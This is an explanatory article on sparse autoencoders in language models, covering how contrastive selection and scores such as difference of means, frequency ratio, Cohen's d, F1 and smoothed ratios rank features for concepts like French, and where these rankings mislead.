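# Attributing concepts to sparse autoencoder features: how contrastive selection works and where it fails

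## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what does it mean to attribute a concept to one?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It expresses each internal state of the larger model as a sum of a few components, called features, from a long fixed list. One feature may become active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, another on faulty computer code. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, use features as candidate units of meaning. Training doesn't name the features, so someone has to decide what each one represents. The evidence for deciding that feature 13,788 represents Chinese, for example, can be much weaker than the label implies.

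### How an activation becomes a list of features

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes an activation vector, which is a list of numbers, for every token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, that vector has 2,304 entries.

Many neurons in a model stand for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Each feature would then have its own direction in the space of activation vectors. This can work only because few features are active on any one token.

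If the hypothesis is right, an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of a small number of directions. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to learn the directions, and a way of computing the weights, from examples. In the notation of Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, it comes down to two equations:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)  (the encoder)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec  (the decoder)

Here x is the activation vector for one token. Each feature has a column in the matrix W_enc. The encoder takes the dot product of x with that column, adds the feature's bias from b_enc, and applies σ, which sets low values to zero. The result is the feature's activation on that token, one entry of z. Each feature also has a row in W_dec, called its decoder direction, with as many entries as x. The decoder multiplies each row by the feature's activation, then adds the rows and the constant vector b_dec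 to get x̂, which should be close to x.

A feature has two sets of weights, an encoder column that determines when it is active and a decoder row that determines what it contributes. Jørgensen and Hansen think the decoder row better indicates what the feature represents, because weights that detect a signal may also reflect other things. This matters for concept attribution because a search usually ranks features by their activations, while attempts to change the model's behaviour use the decoder direction.

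Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus, in most designs, a penalty on either the sum of the activations or the number of nonzero ones, weighted by a coefficient λ. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without the penalty the autoencoder could memorise its training data and disentangle nothing, while too heavy a penalty loses information. The objective does not refer to concepts, but researchers hope that because a sentence touches on few concepts, a description that has to be short will tend to have one entry per concept.

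Designs differ mainly in σ. Suppose three features reach it with the values 2.1, 0.3 and −0.4.

- ReLU keeps positive values and zeroes the rest, which leaves 2.1 and 0.3.
- JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold that training sets separately for each feature; with thresholds of 0.5, only 2.1 survives.
- TopK keeps the K largest values, so with K = 1 only 2.1 survives, and whether a feature counts as active on a token depends partly on its competitors.

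In early work on language models, Bricken and colleagues decomposed a single layer of 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 features. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) addressed the same problem of neurons with several unrelated meanings in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, first circulated in September 2023. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then applied the method to a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

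Most people who search for a concept today start with a dictionary that someone else has trained and released, typically with 16,384 to 131,072 features per layer. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models with 32,000 to 128,000 features, of which 50 or 100 can be active on a token, at most about 0.3%. Google's second suite of dictionaries for its Gemma models ranges from 16,000 to a million features, and Google generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000 on the model card *gemma scope 2 4b it*.

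*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls the learned directions "latents" and reserves "feature" for the hypothetical units from which the model builds its own representations. The distinction is sensible because a latent may not match any of these units. But much of the literature on concept attribution calls latents "features", which causes confusion.

### From the concept to the feature

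The 2023 version of the Huben and Cunningham paper counts it as a strength that the method needs only unlabelled activations, but this means the features have to be labelled separately. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish features from concepts. A feature is a numerical value, one of many that together describe an input. A concept is a qualitative characteristic, stated in ordinary language, that an input may or may not have. A feature is interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

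One way to match a concept to a feature is to start from the feature. A researcher collects the texts on which it is most active and asks a language model what they have in common. To check the proposed concept, a language model can mark where it appears in other texts, and the researcher measures how well those marks agree with the feature's activations. This method works for very large dictionaries, but a label based on the strongest examples may not describe the weaker ones. For example, the highest activations of Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions.

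The other way, contrastive selection, starts from the concept. A researcher gathers texts in which the concept is present (the concept prompts) and texts in which it is absent (the contrastive prompts), runs both sets through the model and the encoder, and looks for the features whose activations differ most between the two sets.

Contrasting prompts helps filter out features that are active but don't represent the concept of interest. Templeton and colleagues often began with a single prompt, and the most active features frequently concerned syntax, punctuation or particular words. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features included one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Requiring a feature to be active on several related prompts and inactive on unrelated ones removed many of these unwanted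 features. The researchers found negative examples especially important for images. After they discarded every feature that was also active on a picture of Taylor Swift, the bridge feature was the most active of those remaining on a picture of the bridge.

French is a convenient example because a sentence and its translation have the same meaning and differ in little besides language, so they can serve as contrastive prompts. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) took 100 entries from a corpus of parallel translations in ten languages. For each feature, they computed the mean activation on French and subtracted the average of its means on the other nine languages. They labeled the features with the largest differences as French features. They did the same for each language, and in most languages one feature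 had a much larger difference than the rest. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 English–French sentence pairs and kept the top three of 16,384 features at each layer.

A contrastive search always returns a top feature, even if the dictionary has none for the concept, because some feature always has the largest difference. Even a very large dictionary can lack one. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in a dictionary of 34 million features. A contrastive search for one of the boroughs without a feature would have produced a ranked list that looked much like any other.

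A sparse autoencoder may not be the right tool for a concept somebody already has in mind. Peng and colleagues argue that it is mainly useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. For known concepts, they cite another group's comparison on 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers using autoencoder features did no better than classifiers using the model's activations directly. That comparison measured accuracy, and a researcher may still want a single feature to inspect or edit, in which case the feature has to be correctly matched to the concept.

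### Detects, represents, produces

"This is the feature for French" can mean at least three things, and papers do not always make clear which one they have shown.

The weakest reading is that the feature *detects* French, meaning that it is active on French text and quiet elsewhere. A contrastive ranking provides direct evidence about this, but a feature can be specific without being sensitive. It is specific if French is present whenever it is active, and sensitive if it is active whenever French is present. Templeton and colleagues measured specificity by having a language model grade roughly 1,000 activations of each of four features. They reported that sensitivity was harder to measure, partly because it is hard to generate an unbiased sample of texts about a concept. A concept can also be split among several narrower features, or a narrow feature can take over cases that a broader one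 should cover. In either case, no single feature is sensitive to the whole concept.

A stronger reading is that the feature *represents* French itself, not something that usually accompanies it. Features that are active on text in a language often aren't specific to that language. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) collected the features in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, that were active on every one of 100 sentences in a given language. They then fed the model strings of random tokens, which belong to no language, and removed every feature that was consistently active on those as well. This eliminated nearly all the candidates, typically leaving fewer than five per language. Many of the removed features responded to things like punctuation and whitespace.

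Comparing French with other languages should filter out features for commas, but it is less effective at filtering out features for whatever French shares with related languages. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, Deng and colleagues found that the second-ranked French feature was also among the top two for Spanish. This is easy to understand because only two of the nine languages they compared with French, Spanish and Portuguese, are Romance languages. A feature active on all three would still be much more active on French than on the other nine on average. They also found decent evidence that the top features do more than respond to a fixed list of words. When they put Spanish text before a French or Korean noun, the Spanish feature became more active on that noun than when the noun stood alone.

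The remaining interpretation is that the feature makes the model *produce* French. Researchers can't test this by observing activations alone, so they intervene in the model while it runs, in one of two ways.

Steering means raising a feature's activation, or fixing it at a chosen value, while the model generates text. The simplest form adds a multiple α of the feature's decoder direction d to the model's internal state h, giving h′ = h + αd. Later layers then compute from the altered state.

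Ablating a feature means setting its activation to zero and measuring how much the model's performance drops, for instance at predicting French text. A drop only on French text suggests that the model was relying on the feature. If performance doesn't drop, the result is ambiguous, because other features may carry the same information.

French does well on both. When Chou and colleagues shifted one feature at one layer by its average French–English difference, Gemma-2-9B continued "Artificial intelligence is important because" with "c'est le futur". Across their four target languages, single-feature edits switched the output language in up to 90% of cases. Deng and colleagues removed everything in the internal state that lay along the directions of the top French features, a somewhat broader change than zeroing their activations. This harmed prediction of French most and Japanese hardly at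 all, but it noticeably harmed Spanish in some layers, as one would expect from the shared feature. By contrast, when Wong and colleagues ablated the top English features they had found, they saw almost no change in most layers, possibly because information about English is spread over many features.

Templeton and colleagues tested separately whether a feature for code errors responds to bugs and whether it affects what the model writes. The feature was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. They noted that this showed only that the feature responded to bugs, so they then changed its value directly. When they gave the model correct code and fixed the feature at three times its maximum activation, the model wrote out an error message. When they gave it faulty code and set the feature to a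 large negative value, it predicted the output the program would have given without the bug.

What a feature responds to may not match what it does. On a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose ablation most affected the answer. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, one of the five most influential, ranked 70th by activation. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it still shows that the most active features are not always the most influential.

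Successful steering does not show that the model normally uses the feature, because an intervention can push the output through a route that the model does not otherwise take. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, point out that a feature may predict sentiment, support steering towards a sentiment, or play a part in the model's own decision about sentiment, and that each of these needs its own test. Chou and colleagues' result therefore establishes that their feature can make Gemma write French, but not that Gemma uses it whenever it writes French unprompted.

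The later sections test the three claims in turn, beginning with detection and the scores that researchers use to rank features.

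## How do contrastive scores rank features?

Evidence that a feature detects a concept usually starts with a score, a single number that compares the feature's activations on the concept prompts with its activations on the contrastive prompts. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen formulas for this score. They differ mainly in whether a feature scores higher for activating strongly or for activating on many prompts, and this difference reverses the ranking of some features.

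### From prompts to pooled activations

Contrastive selection runs both sets of prompts through the model and then the encoder. The toxicity search in *Qwen-Scope*, for example, used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts in each of 13 languages. The encoder computes an activation for every feature on every token, and three steps turn these activations into a ranking.

1. For each feature and each prompt, combine the token activations into one number, the pooled activation.
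2. Score each feature by comparing its pooled activations on the two sets.
3. Sort the features by score and keep the top k.

Pooling gets little discussion in most papers, but it can decide the outcome before any score comes into play.

Suppose a prompt has ten tokens. A "spike" feature has an activation of 8 on the third token and 0 on the rest, while a "steady" feature has an activation of 1 on all ten. Maximum pooling gives the spike feature a score of 8 and the steady feature a score of 1. Mean pooling gives them 0.8 and 1, and using only the last token gives them 0 and 1.

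Maximum pooling suits concepts that show up in a word or two. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared text containing step-by-step reasoning with text that had none. It used the maximum because this keeps the most salient activation and is less sensitive to the length of the text and to repetitions of the same cue. That is only partly true of length, because although a longer text does not dilute the maximum, it gives a feature more chances to be active. A feature that is active on a random 1% of tokens will be active somewhere in about 18% of 20-token prompts and 87% of 200-token prompts. If the concept prompts are worked solutions and the contrastive prompts are answers alone, such a feature will look strongly associated with reasoning. *Qwen-Scope* has the same problem, since it counts a feature as active on a text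 if any token activates it.

Mean pooling favours features that stay active throughout a text, such as those for a language or a style, and dilutes features for single words. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports a severe loss from averaging in models that control robots. Averaging over the 50 tokens that encode a robot's next movements removed the distinction between approaching an object and handling it, and one model's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. This was a test of how well the autoencoder reconstructs the model's state, not of feature ranking, but averaging would also dilute a feature that is active only during the approach.

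The last token has a theoretical advantage. A language model reads from left to right, so only the activation at the final position can reflect the whole prompt. Gerlach (2026) used the last token for this reason in *Explaining and Steering Large Language Model Behavior via Sparse Autoencoders*. This choice works best when the prompt stops exactly where the concept matters. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well various methods recover concepts such as animals and countries, uses prompts like "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is", so that the last token comes just before the concept word. Gerlach's prompts were Reddit comments that express an emotion, and they don't necessarily end where the emotion appears. If an angry comment ends in a full stop, a feature active only on the insult in the middle gets a zero.

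Jørgensen and Hansen use a fourth pooling method, the share of a text's tokens on which the feature is active. This share ignores how strongly the feature activates. It is 0.1 for the spike feature and 1 for the steady feature.

### Scores based on means

After pooling, two pairs of numbers summarise much of a feature's behaviour. The first pair, m⁺ and m⁻, is its mean pooled activation on the concept prompts and on the contrastive prompts. The second pair, f⁺ and f⁻, is its activation frequency, the share of prompts in each set on which it is active at all. Four invented features show how the scores behave.

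| Feature | f⁺ | f⁻ | m⁺ | m⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 60 | 55 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

Feature A is active on one concept prompt in twenty and no contrastive prompts. Feature B is active on most concept prompts and few contrastive prompts. Feature C is active on every prompt, but a little more strongly when the concept is present. Feature D is active on nearly all concept prompts and almost a third of contrastive prompts.

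The simplest score is the difference of means, m⁺ − m⁻, which Chou and colleagues used to find their French features. It combines frequency and strength, because a feature's mean rises when the feature activates either more often or more strongly. The score also depends on the scale of a feature's activations. C ranks first with a difference of 5, ahead of B with 2.8, although C's mean rises by only 9%. If C's activations were a tenth as large, with the same pattern across prompts, C would rank last.

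Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025), in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, use a clipped version of this difference in a method called ContrastiveSteer:

s = max(m⁺ − m⁻, 0) / (the largest such value in the dictionary)

Clipping gives a score of zero to every feature that is more active on ordinary text than on the target topic. The division puts the scores between 0 and 1, so they can be used directly as steering weights without a top-k cut-off. Neither operation changes the order of the features with positive scores, so C still ranks first.

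One of the method's filters has a larger effect. Joshi and colleagues used 200 Wikipedia passages as the contrast text and excluded any feature active on fewer than 20 of them, because sparse activity can make the estimates unreliable. A would be active on none of those passages and B on about ten, so the filter would remove the two most specific features in the example and leave C and D. The filter is a reasonable precaution against noise, but a feature that is never active on general text is often the kind the search is meant to find.

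Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, wanted to stop an image generator from producing particular objects and styles. They score each feature by its share of the total activation:

s = m⁺ / (Σm⁺ + δ) − m⁻ / (Σm⁻ + δ)

Each sum runs over every feature in the dictionary, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An image generator removes noise in many steps, so the score is computed separately at each step. According to the paper, the normalisation keeps features that are active for many concepts from dominating the scores.

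Normalisation can change the ranking only when one set of prompts produces more total activation than the other. Within each set, the formula divides every feature's activation by the same total, so a feature with large activations still has a large share. If the two totals are equal, the ranking is the same as for the difference of means, and C is first again. Suppose instead that the totals are 1,100 for the concept prompts and 1,000 for the contrastive prompts. C's activation rose by 9% while the total rose by 10%, so its share fell and it drops from first place to last. The score therefore measures whether a feature grew faster than the dictionary as a whole, which is useful if the concept prompts happen to be richer or more detailed than the others.

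### Scores based on frequencies

The frequency difference, f⁺ − f⁻, counts each prompt once, however strong the activation, so C scores exactly zero. D ranks first with 0.60 and B second with 0.55.

*Qwen-Scope* ranked features for toxicity this way and then used the top few as a classifier, flagging a text if any of them was active on any token. With at most ten features from one layer, the classifier reached an F1 score (explained below) above 0.90 on English texts not used to select the features. So a simple score can find good detectors, at least for a concept that is often identifiable from a few words.

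B and D are close on this score, but they would be useful for different things. D misses one concept prompt in ten, and B misses four. D is also active on six times as many contrastive prompts. Subtraction treats an extra ten points of coverage as worth exactly ten points of false alarms. A ratio puts much more weight on false alarms. Ma and colleagues used one as an alternative score:

frequency ratio = (f⁺ + ε) / (f⁻ + ε)

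Here ε is a smoothing constant of 0.01, which keeps the ratio finite for features like A. B now ranks first with a score of about 10, A moves up to second with 6, and D scores 3.

### Scores based on separation

A difference of means does not show whether the two sets overlap. C averages 60 on one set and 55 on the other. If its activation varies by only a point or two from prompt to prompt, it's an excellent detector, and if it varies by thirty points it is nearly useless. Cohen's d, the main score in Ma and colleagues' study, divides the difference by the typical spread:

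d = (m⁺ − m⁻) / s

where s is the pooled standard deviation, a combined measure of how much the activations vary within each set. If s is 10, C has a d of 0.5, which statisticians conventionally call a medium effect. If s is 2, its d is 2.5, which is very large. Doubling all of a feature's activations doubles both the difference and the spread, so d stays the same. The score rewards a difference that is consistent across prompts, in whatever units the feature happens to use.

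Frequency matters here too, because a feature that is active on only a few prompts varies a lot. Suppose the two sets are the same size and that, within each set, A, B and D each have one fixed value whenever they are active. Then d is 1.55 for D, 1.52 for B and 0.32 for A. A's few large activations raise its mean on the concept prompts, but they raise the spread even more.

Grant and colleagues multiply d by the share of samples on which the feature is among the most active, which gives frequency a second way to affect the score. If two features have nearly equal d, as B and D do, the one that is active more often will generally rank higher.

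ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen concept prompt has a higher pooled activation than a randomly chosen contrastive prompt, usually with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means chance-level separation, and 1 means perfect separation. The score depends only on the order of the activations, so their scale does not affect it, and one very large value has no more influence than one slightly above the rest. Ties are common because most features are inactive on most prompts. A feature that is never active on contrastive prompts has an AUC of 0.5 + f⁺/2, so A gets only 0.525, while B and D get about 0.79 and 0.80.

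*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a rescaled AUC to look for features that match known markings of *Heliconius* butterflies. It takes each feature's maximum activation over an image and calculates 2 × |AUC − 0.5|, which ranges from 0 to 1. Because of the absolute value, a feature that is reliably inactive when the marking is present scores as highly as one that is reliably active. The score is therefore useful for finding any feature that separates two groups of butterflies, but poorly suited to finding one that represents the marking.

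### Features as classifiers

Another family of scores treats each feature as a classifier that gives a yes-or-no answer. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data where the true features are known, counts any activation above zero as a yes. Precision is then the share of yes answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that get a yes. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low:

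F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision measures how specific a feature is to the concept, and recall measures how sensitive it is. Jørgensen and Hansen chose F1, which combines the two, because they wanted features that were both specific and sensitive. A feature with high precision but low recall may represent a subcategory of the concept, such as one sport among many, while a feature with high recall but low precision may represent something broader than the concept.

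If the two sets are the same size and any activation counts as a positive prediction, F1 = 2f⁺ / (1 + f⁺ + f⁻). D scores highest at 0.82, followed by B at 0.73. C scores 0.67 even though it is active on every prompt, so whether it is active carries no information. A researcher who sees an F1 of 0.67 should therefore compare it with the score of an always-active feature on the same data.

F1 also depends on how common the concept is in the sample. If only one prompt in ten contained the concept, B's F1 would fall from 0.73 to 0.59, with no change in how the feature behaves. This was a problem for Jørgensen and Hansen, who were matching features to many labels at once, using the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Some tags are much rarer than others, so their F1 scores are not comparable. They used a calibrated F1, which calculates what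 the score would be if the concept had a fixed frequency π₀:

calibrated F1 = 2f⁺ / (1 + f⁺ + r·f⁻), where r = (1 − π₀) / π₀

In this version, a feature counts as present in a post if it is active on more than a fraction τ of the post's tokens. f⁺ is the fraction of posts with the tag in which the feature is present, and f⁻ is the fraction of posts without the tag in which it is present. For each feature and tag, values of τ from 0.05 to 0.95 were tried and the best was kept.

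They set π₀ to 0.001, which makes r equal to 999 and penalizes false alarms extremely heavily, whereas a π₀ of one half would make r equal to 1. They chose this value by trial and error, because the pipeline worked much better with a low π₀. They attribute this to users leaving out tags for side topics. For example, someone may mention Europe in a post tagged only with "PhD" and "Applications". A Europe feature is right to be active on that post, but the tags make this look like an error. Penalizing false alarms heavily raises the best τ, so the feature counts as a yes only for posts where the topic takes up a good part of the text.

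This setting changes the ranking of the invented features. If any activation still counts as a yes, A moves from last place under ordinary F1 to first, because it has no false alarms. B is a distant second, and D is third. The actual method searches over τ, which would make the change in ranking smaller, since a feature like D might have fewer false alarms at a higher threshold. Calibration does not remove noise either. In simulations, Jørgensen and Hansen found that the score was erratic with few positive examples, so they ignored tags that occurred fewer than 50 times.

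Appapogu and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which counts all four possible outcomes: true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN).

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance. By convention, a feature that is active on every prompt also gets 0, so C loses the inflated score it had under F1. For each feature, they try nine thresholds, set at quantiles of its activations, and keep the best result. The score therefore depends again on how strongly a feature activates. A threshold of zero can't separate the sets using C, but a threshold of 57 might separate them quite well.

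Picking the best of nine also slightly inflates every score. With about 65,000 features in the dictionary, that means nearly 600,000 attempts to match one set of labels, and some will succeed by luck. With only a few dozen prompts, the top scores need checking on new prompts.

### Combining strength and frequency

Gerlach built several scores from separate measurements of strength and frequency, which makes the trade-off easy to see. For strength, the thesis uses c⁺ and c⁻, the mean activations over only those prompts on which the feature is active:

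magnitude score = (c⁺ − c⁻) / (c⁻ + ε)

Feature D is active three times as often on concept prompts, but its mean when active is 4 in both sets, so its magnitude score is zero. Feature A has a c⁺ of 20 and is never active on the contrastive prompts. If c⁻ counts as zero in that case, only the small constant ε is left in the denominator, and A's score is very large.

Gerlach's preferred formula, the power score, starts from the relative gap:

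relative gap = (m⁺ − m⁻) / (m⁺ + ε)

This removes the dependence on scale, so C falls to 0.08. But every feature that is silent on the contrastive prompts gets almost exactly 1, even if it was active on a single concept prompt. A therefore wins. The power score corrects for this by multiplying the gap by a power of the activation frequency:

power score = relative gap × (f⁺)^α

With α = 0.5, A falls to 0.22 and B wins with 0.72, ahead of D with 0.63.

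The exponent matters as much as the formula, because changing α alone can put any of the four features first. With α = 0.01, frequency hardly affects the score, and A still ranks first. B ranks first with α = 0.5, and D with α = 1. With α = 20, a feature keeps its score only if it is active on nearly every concept prompt, and C ranks narrowly ahead of D. Gerlach tested exponents across this whole range.

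The thesis also takes the harmonic mean of the magnitude score and the frequency difference, which Gerlach likens to a logical AND because the result is low if either part is low. B ranks first again, but D scores zero because its strength is the same in both sets, which seems harsh for a feature with 90% coverage. A simple average of the two parts has the opposite fault. It ranks A first because A's magnitude score is so large, even though A is inactive on 95% of the concept prompts.

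The table's results are for sets of equal size. Any activation counts as a positive prediction for F1 and the Matthews correlation, and the smoothing constants in Gerlach's scores are close to zero. Doubling all of one feature's activations would change only the difference of means.

| Score | A | B | C | D | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 2.4 | C |
| Frequency difference | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.60 | D |
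| F1 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.82 | D |
| Matthews correlation | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.61 | D |
| Relative gap | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.67 | A |
| Power score, α = 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.63 | B |
| Harmonic mean | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 | B |

B ranks first or second in every row. A feature that is active on most concept prompts and few other prompts ranks high under any formula. The choice of score matters most for features that are rare, dense or only partly specific to the concept.

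### How many features to keep

The cut-off varies a lot between studies. Ma and colleagues keep 100 features, Gerlach keeps 50 from each ranking, Appapogu and colleagues keep 16 at most, and the toxicity classifier in *Qwen-Scope* uses ten or fewer. Cywiński and Deja found that nearly all features score close to zero, so they keep those above a chosen percentile rather than a fixed number.

Where to cut off the list depends on what it is for. The toxicity classifier gained little from features after the first few. But when Gerlach counted the features in each ranking that were relevant to an emotion, the count kept growing roughly in proportion to the length of the list, up to the fiftieth place. A few features may be enough to detect a concept even when many more are related to it.

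### Do the scores agree on real features?

Ma and colleagues tested whether three scores select the same features. They ranked the features of one layer of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct by Cohen's d, by ROC-AUC and by frequency ratio, and compared the top 100 from each list. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For example, two lists of 100 with 80 features in common have a similarity of 80/120, or 0.67. They found substantial overlap between every pair of lists and concluded that the three scores mostly select the same features.

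The choice of scores partly explains why this result seems to conflict with the example, in which each of the four features can come first. The comparison left out the difference of means, which ranks C first, and the relative gap, which ranks A first. Cohen's d and ROC-AUC both measure how well the two sets separate. For a feature that is inactive most of the time, this depends largely on how often it is active in each set, which the frequency ratio measures directly.

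To enter any of the comparison's three lists, a feature also needed a Cohen's d of at least 0.3, an AUC of at least 0.6 and a statistically significant difference between the sets. With ties counted as half, a feature must be active on at least 20% of the concept prompts to reach an AUC of 0.6. This filter would therefore have removed A before the frequency ratio could rank it above D. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, a paper from October 2026, similarly considers only features that are active at the final position on at least 10% of prompts in one of its tests.

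The filter may even have produced most of the overlap. If only slightly more than 100 features passed it, any two rankings would return nearly the same list. Ma and colleagues do not say how many passed, but two results suggest that not many did. The lists for ROC-AUC and frequency ratio have the same average Cohen's d, 0.830, and the same average AUC, 0.667, which would be unlikely if they contained different features. For Gemma-2-9B, on the same dataset, the results cover only 78 features instead of the usual 100, presumably because no others qualified.

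Jaccard similarity also ignores order. B and D could be in all three lists but swap places at the top. The swap makes no difference if researchers keep 100 features, but it matters if they keep only the top one and call it the feature for reasoning.

Gerlach's comparison covered a wider range of scores, had no common filter and found much less agreement. Gerlach looked for features related to six emotions in a dictionary of 131,072 features for Gemma 2 9B. For each candidate, Gerlach found the five output tokens that its decoder direction most promotes, and a language model judged from these tokens whether the feature was relevant to the emotion. One feature judged relevant to joy promotes "celebration" and "celebrate".

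The judge accepted an average of 49.5 features per emotion from all the rankings combined. The best single ranking, the power score with α = 0.2, included only 27.8 of them. The frequency difference had 25.0, the harmonic mean 21.5 and the difference of means 16.5. The magnitude score had 6.0 and the simple average of magnitude and frequency 5.7, as one would expect if features like A had filled their lists. Extreme exponents also did badly, with 12.7 at α = 0.01 and 7.2 at α = 20.

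These counts are rough, because five tokens are weak evidence of what a feature represents, and Gerlach found that small changes to the judge's instructions could make it too permissive or too strict. But the gaps between the scores are too large to be caused by the judge alone. To improve the results, Gerlach merges lists that contain different errors. Combining the top 50 for α = 0.01 with the top 50 for α = 0.2 raised the number of relevant features to 36.2, although the α = 0.01 list was weak by itself.

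Merging lists can recover features that one formula ranks too low, but it cannot correct for badly chosen prompts. If every concept prompt is more formal than every contrastive prompt, a feature for formal writing will score well on Cohen's d, ROC-AUC and F1, and their agreement will not be evidence that the feature represents the concept.

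## What does smoothing do to the ranking?

Some contrastive scores divide by a feature's activation frequency or mean activation on the contrastive prompts, which is zero for many features. Suppose there are 1,000 concept prompts and 1,000 contrastive prompts. A rare feature is active on three concept prompts and no contrastive ones, so the ratio of its two frequencies is infinite. A common feature is active on 400 concept prompts and 20 contrastive ones, so its ratio is 20. The raw ratio ranks the rare feature above the common one, even though the rare feature was active on only three prompts.

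Three prompts are weak evidence. If a feature unrelated to the concept is active on three of the 2,000 prompts, there is about a one in eight chance that all three are concept prompts. If a dictionary contained 1,000 such features, about 125 of them would have infinite ratios by luck, enough to fill a top-100 list.

Ma and colleagues prevent this by adding a smoothing constant, ε = 0.01, to both frequencies in their ratio, (f⁺ + ε) / (f⁻ + ε). The rare feature now scores 0.013 / 0.01 = 1.3, and the common feature scores 0.41 / 0.03 = 13.7. The constant also caps the score at (1 + ε) / ε, which is 101 when ε is 0.01. A feature reaches this cap when it is active on every concept prompt and no contrastive prompt.

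If the constant is too small, the original problem comes back:

| ε | Rare feature | Common feature | Coverage needed to beat the common feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 4.2 | 32% |
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 13.7 | 13% |
| 0.001 | 4.0 | 19.1 | 1.8% |
| 0.0001 | 31 | 19.9 | 0.19% |

The order flips near ε = 0.00016. The last column shows how often a feature that is never active on contrastive prompts must be active on concept prompts to overtake the common feature. At ε = 0.01, it must be active on about 127 concept prompts in 1,000, and at ε = 0.0001, two are enough.

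Rearranging the formula makes the role of ε clearer:

smoothed ratio = 1 + (f⁺ − f⁻) / (f⁻ + ε)

If ε is much larger than every f⁻, all features have nearly the same denominator, and they rank as they would by frequency difference. If ε is tiny, they rank as they would by the raw ratio, with features that have no false alarms at the top. In between, ε determines how rare false alarms have to be before reducing them further has little effect on the score. With f⁺ at 40% and ε at 0.01, cutting f⁻ from 20% to 10% nearly doubles the score, but cutting it from 0.1% to zero raises the score by only a tenth.

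There is little evidence on which value works best in practice. Ma and colleagues report results for 0.01 only. Gerlach tested a wide range of exponents but reports no such test for ε. The closest thing to one comes from Jørgensen and Hansen, whose calibrated F1 contains a smoothing constant in disguise. When they set the concept's assumed frequency to 0.001, a feature's score is proportional to

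f⁺ / (f⁻ + (1 + f⁺) / 999)

so the denominator never falls below about 0.001. Their preference for a low assumed frequency therefore amounts to light smoothing, but they attribute its success to incomplete tags, so it may not carry over to other searches. Recomputing a ranking for several values of ε is cheap once the activations are stored, and it would show whether the top features depend on the choice.

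### Smoothing as imaginary prompts

Language models based on word counts had the same problem long before sparse autoencoders. A word that didn't occur in the training text got a probability of zero, and so did every sentence containing it. The standard fix, additive smoothing, adds a small number α to every count, as if each word had occurred α more times.

The same idea works for features. Let k⁺ and k⁻ be the numbers of concept and contrastive prompts on which a feature is active. If both sets contain n prompts, additive smoothing gives the ratio

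(k⁺ + α) / (k⁻ + α)

which is the same as the smoothed ratio with ε = α/n. Ma and colleagues compared 1,000 texts of each kind, so their ε of 0.01 is equivalent to ten imaginary texts in each set on which the feature is active. For the rare feature, this gives (3 + 10) / (0 + 10), or 1.3 again.

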